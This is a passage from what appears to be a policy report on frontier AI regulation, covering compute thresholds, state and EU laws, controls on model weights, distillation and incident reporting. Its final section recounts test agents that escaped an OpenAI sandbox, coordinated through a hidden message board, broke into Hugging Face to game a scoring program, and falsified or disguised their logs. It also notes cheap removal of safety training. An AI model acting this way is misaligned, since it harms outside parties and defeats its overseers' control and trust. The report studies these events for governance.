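| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
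| Nemotron-4 340B | 2024 | 1.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Grok-3 | 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | Yes | No |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | No | No |

Nvidia's Nemotron-4 is above the European training-compute threshold and Kimi K2.5 is below it, although Kimi is much newer and scored almost as high as GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index.

Lowering the threshold would cover more of the capable models trained with less compute, but it would also cover more harmless ones. To keep covering abilities that took 10^25 FLOP to train in 2023, the European Commission would have to lower the threshold as training became more efficient. If efficiency tripled every year, the threshold would be 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP after three years. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP by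 May 2025, so the Commission would have to supervise hundreds of models, most of them harmless.

Erben and colleagues would raise the threshold to 10^26 and review it twice a year, so that it covers only the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Of the 25 models on Epoch AI's 2025 list with a numerical estimate, only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 were above 10^26. But Epoch AI's median projection was about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, so that threshold would not stay selective for long. Erben and colleagues also consider a threshold that moves automatically, for example one set at a tenth of the largest known training run. The largest run that Epoch AI knows of is Grok 4's, which would now put the threshold at 5 × 10^25. A moving threshold keeps the workload manageable, but developers starting to plan a model could not be sure which rules would apply to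 it.

### Compute as a first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (2024). They agree that compute is a poor measure of danger and argue that regulators should use it only as a first filter, to pick out models for closer examination. Evaluations and other evidence should then determine what a developer must do. Compute suits the first step because developers know it early, it is hard to reduce without losing capability, and it tracks cost closely enough for a threshold to spare most small companies. Heim also co-wrote the JRC study, which takes much the same view.

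This is a good answer to the complaint about ordinary models. If closer examination shows that Nemotron-4 is harmless, the regulator can exempt it through the rebuttal procedure. But the European law follows the idea only partly, because a provider whose model crosses the threshold takes on all the duties at once and must then argue for an exemption.

The answer is weaker for models that the filter misses, because a regulator that relies on compute has no reason to examine a distilled model below the threshold, however capable it is. The Commission's power to designate such models partly addresses this, but it has to notice them first, and it has lowered the priority of its work on the criteria for designation.

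Whether the gap matters depends on the threshold's purpose. If regulators want early warning of new abilities, they can tolerate missing Kimi K2.5. GPT-5 was above the European threshold, and an office that had examined it closely would have had a good idea of what a downloadable model could do by January 2026. If regulators want everyone who offers a dangerous capability to take precautions, the threshold fails, because later developers need less compute to reach the same capability.

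Open weights make that early warning more urgent. In a controlled test described by Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 used security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. Regulation could have required the developer to test the model before release, but duties on the developer cannot stop someone who has already downloaded it. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, would gain more from hearing about the ability when a closed model first showed it, because it could then get its fixes to users faster.

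### Checking a developer's figure

The European system relies on developers to report their own training compute. Erben and colleagues worry that developers may cheat by reporting too low a figure or by not declaring a model at all.

The study recommends that developers report two estimates of training compute, one based on the model's design and one on the hardware, so that the AI Office can compare them. A developer that filed a false report would then have to keep several figures consistent, including the number of chips, the length of training and the amount of electricity used. But honest estimates by the two methods can differ by a factor of two, and the study considers a gap implausible only when it exceeds a factor of ten. A developer that used 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP and reported 9 × 10^24, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25, would be hard to catch this way.

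Outsiders can use test scores to roughly check a developer's declared training compute, because a model that scores unusually well for its declared compute may have used more. Epoch AI tried this on models whose compute it knew, and its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated that Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B used 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which would have wrongly put the model above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. Distillation makes the check even less reliable, because a distilled model performs better than its compute suggests.

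Cloud companies could give much better evidence, because their billing records are enough to calculate an upper limit on the size of a customer's training run. But about three quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so the Commission would need foreign governments to help or the companies to volunteer the records. Some developers also own their data centres or belong to the same corporate group as their cloud supplier, and others could split the work among several suppliers.

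To find undeclared models, Erben and colleagues suggest customer identity checks, a register of large computing clusters and protection for employees who report violations. The register works best while few organisations have enough chips to train a model above the threshold. Protecting whistleblowers can help at a company of any size, if an employee knows about the violation and is willing to report it.

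### Counting users instead of operations

The AI Act also lets the Commission consider a model's reach as one factor in deciding whether to designate it. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the European market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Unlike crossing 10^25 FLOP, reaching that number of users doesn't trigger the duties automatically.

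In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) worked out for the JRC how regulators might use this factor. They define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. They are concerned about bias that does little harm in any one conversation but a lot across millions. A chatbot that slants its answers on a political question could shift public opinion even if it is far from the most capable model. They argue that such harms are almost certainly happening already, while catastrophic misuse of a highly capable model would be more severe but is less certain.

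Röttger and colleagues propose that companies offering models to the public or to their own staff report each month how many people in the EU made more than a set number of requests to each model. The authorities would add up the figures from every company hosting the same model, which matters for open-weight models because many firms may offer them. The researchers expect the reporting duty to start at thousands of users and cover hundreds of companies. Reach would count towards systemic risk only when a model had millions of users. The researchers reject download counts as a substitute because these do not show how many people use a model or where those people live.

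Reach is a more durable criterion than training compute for harms that come from wide use, because better algorithms don't reduce a model's number of users. Regulators can learn almost nothing from it about a model that a few criminals run on their own hardware. It also depends somewhat on concentration, since an authority can collect monthly figures from a hundred large hosts more easily than from thousands of small ones.

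### Compute and revenue in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, combines a compute threshold with a test of company size. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by its developer. Any company that trains such a model must publish basic information about it upon release and report critical safety incidents. If the company and its affiliates have combined annual revenue above $500 million, it must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

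Under SB 53, a hypothetical start-up with $50 million of revenue that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP has the lighter duties. A hypothetical company with $5 billion of revenue whose largest model took 8 × 10^25 FLOP has none, although that model would be well above the European threshold. The revenue test exempts small companies from the heavier duties. It does not extend the law to capable models trained with less compute, because the compute test comes first. If Epoch AI's speculative estimate of GPT-5's training compute is right, that model on its own would not count as a frontier model in California.

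New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that the state legislature passed in June 2025 measured company size by spending rather than revenue, and applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute to train frontier models. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. This provision was aimed at models trained at low cost on the answers of expensive ones, but to enforce it the state would have needed evidence of whose answers a developer had used. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law, including by adopting the $500 million revenue test.

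California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the state's definitions. The legislature would then have to pass any change. The European Commission can act without a new law, but it has so far made little use of that power.

Congress is considering bills that would give the government stronger powers. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The definition of "advanced" would matter more under this bill than in California, because wrongly including an ordinary model would delay its release as well as add paperwork,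 and leaving out a dangerous one would let its developer skip the review.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025) that the law should apply to large AI developers as companies, whatever the properties of their individual models. A regulator could identify these developers by how much they spend on AI research and development, without having to decide whether the compute used to train a teacher model counts toward its student's total, or whether an updated model counts as a new one.

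They also argue that some risks come from how a company operates. A company may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, or lose valuable research to a spy. How well it handles these dangers depends on its security, management and decision-making, which affect all its models. Banking regulators similarly examine how a bank manages risk overall as well as its individual loans. *Three challenges facing compute-based AI policies* lists regulating organisations among the possible remedies for the weaknesses of FLOP counts.

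A spending threshold can miss a company that produces a dangerous model on a small budget. One set high enough to cover only the leading American companies could leave out Chinese developers, which spend far less on compute but publish models that are only months behind. A lower threshold would cover more of these developers, but also many companies that spend a lot on AI without training advanced models. A company could also avoid the threshold by moving its training to an affiliate, which is why California counts affiliates' revenue.

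Company size is a better trigger than training compute for duties about security, internal use and management. Individual models still need scrutiny, because a large developer may release dozens and only a few will need expensive tests. California's law partly follows this approach, but a company's size matters only if it trains a model above 10^26 FLOP.

### When the same ability takes a tenth of the compute

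A training-compute threshold applies to a training run, and through it to the company responsible. Suppose an ability takes 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train today, so that any new model with it is above the European threshold. If the compute required fell tenfold, a developer could produce the same ability with 3 × 10^24 FLOP and have none of the European duties for systemic risk. Even at 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the model would be below California's threshold. Regulators could lower their thresholds to keep covering models with this ability, but they would soon have more models than they could examine.

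Even if training gets cheaper, the leading developers would still exceed the threshold, because they put their savings into larger training runs. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train the most advanced language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The main problem with a fixed threshold at the frontier is that it also covers more and more companies behind the leaders. Duties based on revenue or number of users don't lapse when training gets cheaper, though they cover different companies and harms than compute thresholds do.

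Thresholds work only if developers count their training compute honestly and cloud companies and foreign governments help check the figures. This is manageable while only a few dozen companies can afford a training run of 10^25 FLOP. A tenfold gain in efficiency would let anyone with about $5 million train an equally capable model without having to notify the Commission, because the training run would fall below the threshold.

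## Controls on model weights and on copying through paid access

Chip controls, cloud customer checks and training-compute thresholds all apply before a model is finished. Once it exists, outsiders can gain its abilities without repeating the training, either by copying its weights or by paying to use it and training another model on its answers. The US government tried to restrict the weights through export law. American developers use contracts, customer checks and monitoring to try to stop people from training other models on the answers. Neither approach works once a developer has published a model's weights.

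### The export control on closed weights

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 is best known for its chip quotas, but it also created an export control on model weights, under the classification number 4E091. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) justified it by the danger that advanced models could help people without expertise to develop chemical or biological weapons, and could support powerful cyberattacks and mass surveillance. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) explains that the control covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. An American developer of such a model would have faced these rules:

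| What the developer does with the weights | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
| Stores them in an American company's data centre in India | No, if the site meets security standards |
| Sells a copy to an Indian bank | Yes, and BIS would probably refuse |
| Sells a copy to a company in China | Yes, and BIS would almost certainly refuse |
| Publishes them for anyone to download | No |

The developer could therefore publish the model for anyone to download, including people in China, but could not sell a copy to a bank in Mumbai. BIS allowed publication because American export rules have long exempted published information, and because it judged that the economic and social benefits of open-weight models outweighed their risks for the time being. A ban on publication might also have failed in court, because American judges have treated source code as a form of speech, though it is unsettled whether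 weights would get the same protection. The conditions that BIS (2025) set for approved data centres end by stating that nothing in them prevents "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code".

The rule also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one, since nobody would need to steal a model if they could download a better one. The control's coverage would have depended on how far open models trailed closed ones. If BIS had compared test scores, a closed model would have dropped out of the control within about three to eight months of its release, based on lags measured in 2026. If BIS had compared training compute, which it called a reasonable proxy for performance, closed models could have stayed under control for much longer, because Moonshot and other open-weight developers get high scores with relatively little compute. On Epoch AI's speculative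 estimate, GPT-5 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train and would have been outside the control from the start.

BIS also claimed authority over weights that foreign companies produced with controlled chips. A developer in Abu Dhabi that trained a large closed model on Nvidia hardware would have needed American permission to export the model. Gibson Dunn doubted that all foreign developers would learn of this claim, or comply with it if they did.

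The rule's security standards for storing weights overseas were probably its most durable part, because such precautions make theft harder however cheap training becomes. Operators had to keep the weights on dedicated machines and limit how fast data could leave those machines over any connection. Stricter limits applied where someone could extract the whole file within six months. For a model with a trillion weights of two bytes each, extraction in that time requires about 127 kilobytes a second, which is slower than most home internet connections.

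None of this took effect in practice, because BIS dropped enforcement before exporters had to comply. The November 2026 rule on remote access formally removed 4E091 and most of the rest of the Diffusion Rule, according to Morrison Foerster. A narrower restriction on transferring weights remains in the January 2026 policy on H200 sales.

### Why a licence cannot recall a file

An export licence requires the owner to get permission before exporting. Chips stay in a warehouse while BIS considers the application, and if it refuses, the buyer gets nothing. The same procedure can stop a law-abiding company from selling its weights abroad. But a thief doesn't apply for a licence, and copying weights leaves the original in place, so nothing goes missing and customs has no shipment to inspect. Gibson Dunn notes that BIS considered evasion a greater risk for weights than for chips, because a copy can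 reach any country instantly.

A government cannot recall model weights once they have been published. A two-terabyte model takes about four and a half hours to download over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. If a government then orders the developer to take the file down, the developer can delete its own copy, but anyone who has already downloaded it can post it again from another country. The government can still fine the developer and perhaps deter the next release.

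### The distillation dispute

The control on weights would not have stopped distillation. BIS's conditions for approved data centres expressly allowed them to sell access to models over the internet. A Chinese developer could therefore train its own model on an American model's outputs without possessing the American model's weights.

By early 2026 Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. In September, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, accused the same three companies as well as Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, which develops the GLM models. The agencies allege that since at least late 2024 the six companies have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok over millions of exchanges, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge,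 and that they used resellers and shared subscriptions to get around restrictions on access from China. They say Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. They also call DeepSeek's well-known $5.6 million training cost figure misleading because it leaves out the value of the data.

Some of the advisory's details are hard to reconcile. It says DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after mid-2025, and R1 had been public since January 2025. DeepSeek released updated versions of R1 and V3 during 2025, so the agencies may have meant those. The advisory's list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to use. These problems don't refute the main allegation, but they leave it uncertain exactly which models were trained on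 which others' outputs.

China's Commerce Ministry rejected the advisory as groundless. Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, published in the state-run *Global Times*, that the ministry considers distillation a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including American ones, and considers it a double standard to call it an attack. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research method, but they object to the scale, the disguised access and the breach of the developers' terms.

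AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes private talks in Chengdu in July at which American officials warned that some collection of model outputs could amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese side said it was open to acting against such theft but made no concrete commitments. Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents, and found that Beijing encourages distillation to bring cheap AI into manufacturing but does not instruct companies to distil American models in particular.

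### How much copying explains

A US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The advisory makes a stronger claim than the official, describing distillation as the core of the six companies' development strategy.

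The technical evidence fits a position between these. Epoch AI guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap in compute several-fold, which could cut a lag of about a year to about six months. That is a large effect, but the companies still have to supply the remaining compute themselves. DeepSeek showed with R1-Zero that reinforcement learning could make a model much better at competition mathematics. The underlying model's training data may have included copied answers, but they do not account for that improvement.

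Most measures show Chinese developers trailing by a fairly steady margin, so the claim that the gap is narrowing is questionable. Distillation may have helped them keep pace with rivals who have far more chips, more than it has helped them catch up. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, who distilled OpenAI's o1 in 2024, warned that relying heavily on distillation could leave developers waiting for other companies' breakthroughs.

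Their project also got a useful result from little data. They selected about 5,000 of o1's answers, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this method attracts developers short of computing power because they can pay for an expensive answer once and reuse it indefinitely.

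### Making answers harder to copy

The simplest defence against copying through paid access is a contract. OpenAI's terms restrict customers from using its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms forbid training competing systems without permission. If a customer breaches the terms, the company can close the account and perhaps sue. But distillation is not illegal in itself, an American court order may be hard to enforce in China, and somebody who bought the output from a reseller may never have agreed to the terms.

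Identity checks would make it harder to hide behind a reseller. They resemble the checks on cloud customers but have to cover far more people, because few data centre customers use the hundreds of chips for months that training a large model requires, while millions buy the text that a distiller needs. A provider could check every customer lightly and reserve thorough checks of ownership for those who buy in bulk or want its most capable model. It could also sell that model only to selected customers, as Epoch AI suggests. Each additional check drives away some honest customers, particularly small companies and researchers abroad, who can turn to Chinese open-weight models that require no identification.

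The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that developers look for accounts and networks whose use resembles systematic data collection. Distilling DeepSeek-R1 takes about four billion tokens, which would be two million answers of 2,000 tokens each. One account requesting that many would stand out, but if a thousand accounts across several providers split the requests, each account's use might pass for that of a busy office. The agencies therefore want model developers, cloud platforms and resellers to share warnings and compare observations. Even then, 5,000 answers would be very hard to distinguish from ordinary work, so detection works better against broad copying than against the copying of one narrow skill.

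The agencies also advise developers to alter their models' answers subtly when they suspect distillation, to make the data less useful for training. If the suspicion is wrong, an honest customer would unknowingly pay for worse answers and might use them in a product or a scientific paper.

Sanctions would be the most forceful response. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu AI, has been on the Entity List since January 2025, so exporters need a licence to supply it with American technology. The United States could add the other five companies, though China has threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acts against its AI companies on these grounds. The threat of listing would matter much more to a company that still wants American chips than to one that relies entirely on Huawei's. Alibaba, one of the six, is also among the ten Chinese companies that Washington cleared to buy H200s.

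### What remains possible with open weights

Since nobody can withdraw a model after publication, the best time to examine it is just before. In Europe, developers have to evaluate any model above the systemic-risk threshold, even if they intend to publish its weights. A useful evaluation must cover both how the model behaves on release and what other people could turn it into. Researchers reversed the safety training of Meta's Llama 2 in 2023 for less than $200, and AISI got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's refusals by asking again. Testers should therefore assume that refusals will disappear and measure what the model can do without them.

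If the tests find something worrying, the developer can still release the model in stages. In 2019 OpenAI published progressively larger versions of GPT-2 over nine months while it watched for misuse. A developer today might first offer paid access on its own servers, where it can monitor use and close accounts, and publish the weights later. In the meantime, it could warn whoever would have to repair the damage. Even a few weeks' notice of what GLM 5.3 could do, for example, might have helped Mozilla release its Firefox fixes faster. The delay helps less if a rival has already published a model with the same ability, and the developer loses control of its own model once it publishes the weights.

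Websites that distribute models, such as Hugging Face, could require a developer to post its test results before a large model goes online. They could also remove a model when an authority shows that it is dangerous, and warn people who have downloaded it about a newly discovered flaw. Removal would stop some casual users, but anyone determined could get the file from a site in another country or from someone who has it. These duties are easier to enforce while most people download from a few popular sites.

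Rules for companies that modify models must define a significant change, and compute is a poor measure of one. The AI Diffusion Rule allowed approved data centres outside allied countries to fine-tune a controlled model using no more than a quarter of its original training compute. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, that much compute would cost about $130 million at the prices Sastry and colleagues assume. The limit made some sense for BIS's aim of keeping advanced model training in allied countries, but it would not prevent the removal of safety training, which costs a few hundred dollars. A better rule would require any company that sells a modified model to test it and tell customers about the changes. This would cover a hospital's software supplier, but not an anonymous person who posts an altered file.

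The US government considered going further in 2024. The NTIA, a Commerce Department agency that advises on telecommunications policy, recommended collecting evidence about the risks of open models and preserving the option to restrict some future classes of weights, but it did not propose restricting the models available then.

### Openness and restraint

Publishing a model's weights lets outside researchers examine and alter its internal workings, which paid access rarely allows. They can look for hidden flaws without the developer's permission and repeat each other's experiments on a version that doesn't change. Publication also creates competition, because start-ups can build on the model without paying a potential rival and several hosts can compete to run it cheaply. For governments and large companies outside the United States, the strongest attraction may be independence. The supplier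 of a closed model can raise its price, retire it, or cut off access on US government orders, but customers who already run an open model on their own machines can keep using it.

The argument for restraint is that publishing a model's weights cannot be undone. A provider that discovers a dangerous ability in a closed model can block some requests and ban some customers, but it can do neither once the weights are public. The people who benefit from open models are also not the ones who bear the risk. For example, a company that saves money by using an open model still benefits if a criminal uses the same model to attack a hospital.

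However, keeping models closed gives less protection than this suggests. Chinese military researchers trained defence systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents reported in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). The protection also depends on which models people can already download. Withholding a model that could help an amateur make a pathogen matters a great deal if no downloadable model can do so yet, but very little if three already can. The case for restraint is therefore strongest for the few dangerous abilities that no open model yet has, and weak as a general objection to publishing weights.

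The effect of withholding weights also depends on which developers do it. In early December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's, and the best American one was about three months further behind. If the United States had banned its own developers from publishing weights, the most capable downloadable model would have been the same.

### When more companies can train the same model

Export controls on weights apply when a model file crosses a border, and limits on distillation apply to customers' accounts. Policies on open weights apply to a developer's decision to publish a model and to the companies that later distribute or modify it.

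Suppose training a model with a certain ability takes 10^26 FLOP and costs about $520 million, and only a handful of companies sell access to such a model. If the compute required fell tenfold, new models with that ability would no longer reach the threshold in 4E091. Many more companies could afford the $52 million to train one, and someone could copy the ability if just one of them checked its customers carelessly or published its weights. Limits on distillation would then stop protecting that ability, though they could still slow the copying of the newest models. Testing before release would remain useful for every model that a developer tested, but more developers could publish models without testing them.

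Limits on distillation need the cooperation of the few companies with the strongest models, and of the cloud platforms and resellers that sell access to them. They therefore also depend on concentration, but in who owns the best models rather than in who owns or makes chips. This concentration could disappear much faster. A competitor to TSMC would take many years to build, whereas any leading developer could publish the weights of its best model tomorrow, and everyone else could then distil it without opening an account. Controls on open weights need the cooperation of whoever publishes the strongest ones. At present those developers are mostly Chinese, so the Chinese government is best placed to require testing before release.

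## Incident reporting after the 2026 agent attacks

Once a developer has published a model's weights, no authority can recall them, but people can still report what the model does. An incident report is an account of a harm or a near miss, sent to somebody who can use it. A developer can report what it sees in training, testing and customers' use of models on its own servers. An organisation that uses a model can report what it did on the organisation's systems. A victim can report the damage, often without knowing whether AI was involved.

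Two sets of events in 2026 tested these kinds of report. In July, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) escaped from an OpenAI test and broke into another company's systems. In the autumn, people used AI agents to attack many organisations, sometimes with cheap open-weight models.

### Who must report, and how fast

The laws written for AI require incident reports from developers covered by the compute and revenue tests described earlier. The laws differ in what counts as an incident and how soon it must be reported.

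| Law | What the developer reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incidents | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, in force for these models since August 2025 | Serious incidents | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" |

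Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The developer must then tell an authority that can respond, such as the police.

California and New York list nearly the same four kinds of critical safety incident: tampering with or theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Deception counts even if it harms nobody, but only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls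 Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White) describes the 72-hour limit as a marked departure from California's law. The limit may be less strict than it looks, because the 72 hours start when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, according to the governor's signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Under that wording, a company could spend two weeks deciding whether a strange event qualified and still report on time, whereas in California it would have one day left to report.

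A report in either state must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Neither law requires it to include which security flaws the model exploited or how many times the developer had run the model without trouble. California exempts the reports from its public records law, though officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary every year.

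The EU AI Act sets no incident-reporting deadline in days for general-purpose models, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, does. It gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Each period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. The developer must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

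Organisations that use AI have far fewer duties. California and New York let any member of the public report a critical safety incident but do not require a company to report what its AI agents have done. The EU AI Act requires users of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report a serious incident immediately to the provider and then to the authorities. The Commission proposed in 2025 to delay the high-risk rules. These rules would usually not cover a software company whose coding agent breaks into a supplier's network.

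Victims' reporting duties come from privacy and cybersecurity laws that apply whatever tool the attacker used. A company in the EU generally has 72 hours to tell the data protection authority about a breach of personal data. A company in Japan must send a preliminary report within about three to five days and, if the breach was malicious, a full report within 60 days.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

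In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack: GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and a research model that it never meant to release. To measure their full ability, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from attacking anyone. It had confined the agents to an isolated environment. Some of the tasks were probably impossible, since OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any of its models. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. They found a way to leave each other messages, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they expected to find material about the test.

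OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's own statements show who learned what, and when:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent use an improvised message board and reach the internet without permission. |
| 27 June | An alert led OpenAI's security staff to similar activity. They advised that the test could continue. |
| 5–6 July | After an outage, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of an internal software service. It rebuilt the service and told the software's maker about the flaw. |
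| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had detected and stopped an intrusion. |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. |
| 19 July | Another alert led OpenAI to stop the test. |
| 20 July | The two companies compared stolen credentials and realised that they were probably investigating the same attack. |
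| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. |

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to report the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack and that the company did not know which model had powered it. By then the company had closed the flaws, replaced the stolen credentials and informed law enforcement. It advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. It could take all these steps without knowing that the attacker was OpenAI's software.

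OpenAI had information it could have used to stop the attack before it began. The team that noticed the message board in May did not make its significance clear to those handling the July outage, and the people who investigated the June alert let the test continue. OpenAI has acknowledged that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

### Which duties applied in July

California's AI law probably did not require OpenAI to report the attack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives two reasons: the law covers only incidents that injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Neither reason fully accounts for the law's deception category, which requires no injury and excludes only evaluations designed to elicit deception. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking,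 and some agents tried to falsify the records of their own actions, so a prosecutor could argue that they deceived their developer. OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool an automatic scoring program, and that the episode did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Even if the law had applied, its 15-day deadline would have done little good. Counted from 20 July, when OpenAI connected its agents with the attack, the deadline would have been 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI had told the public. Counted from the June alert, it would have been 12 July, when the agents were already inside Hugging Face. New York's 72-hour deadline, which was not yet in force, would have ended on 30 June, in time to help, but only if OpenAI's staff had decided on 27 June that they had a critical safety incident, and they had not thought it serious enough to stop the test.

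The European duty fits this case better. The code's five-day reporting deadline for cybersecurity breaches covers cyberattacks, so a report would have been due by 25 July. It is less clear whether the Act covers the research model, which did most of the damage but never went on the market. Either way, the Commission could not enforce the duty until 2 August. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities.

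SB 53 also requires large developers to regularly send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. These summaries could alert the state to a risky test programme before anything goes wrong, if the developer has recognised the risk.

### What METR's investigation added

OpenAI invited two people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research to work at its offices for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, draws on about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents exchanged. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Some of them attacked Hugging Face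 even though they recognised that doing so was outside their task.

The investigation also changed the explanation of the attack. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said the models had gone to Hugging Face for test solutions. METR found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked. They had already found a way to produce the answers, but wrongly believed the program would reject an answer obtained by cheating. OpenAI's first account would lead other developers to keep test answers off the internet. They should also remove impossible tasks, or let agents give up without penalty, if the agents were trying to get credit for such tasks.

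In about 7 per cent of the records METR evaluated, an agent had disguised some of its commands. All the examples METR saw were small, but they mean future investigators cannot assume an agent's log is accurate.

METR did not examine the earlier incidents in training, the agents' later takeover of some of OpenAI's own systems, or OpenAI's response. It therefore could not judge whether the company should have acted on the warnings of May and June. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR says the removals did not matter to its conclusions except where the report notes otherwise. The investigators had too many records to read themselves, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

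METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have outsiders investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigations. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had already documented dozens of other such incidents across all the major AI companies.

### What California alleges

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", on the grounds that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and that it misled the public about how closely it supervised such tests.

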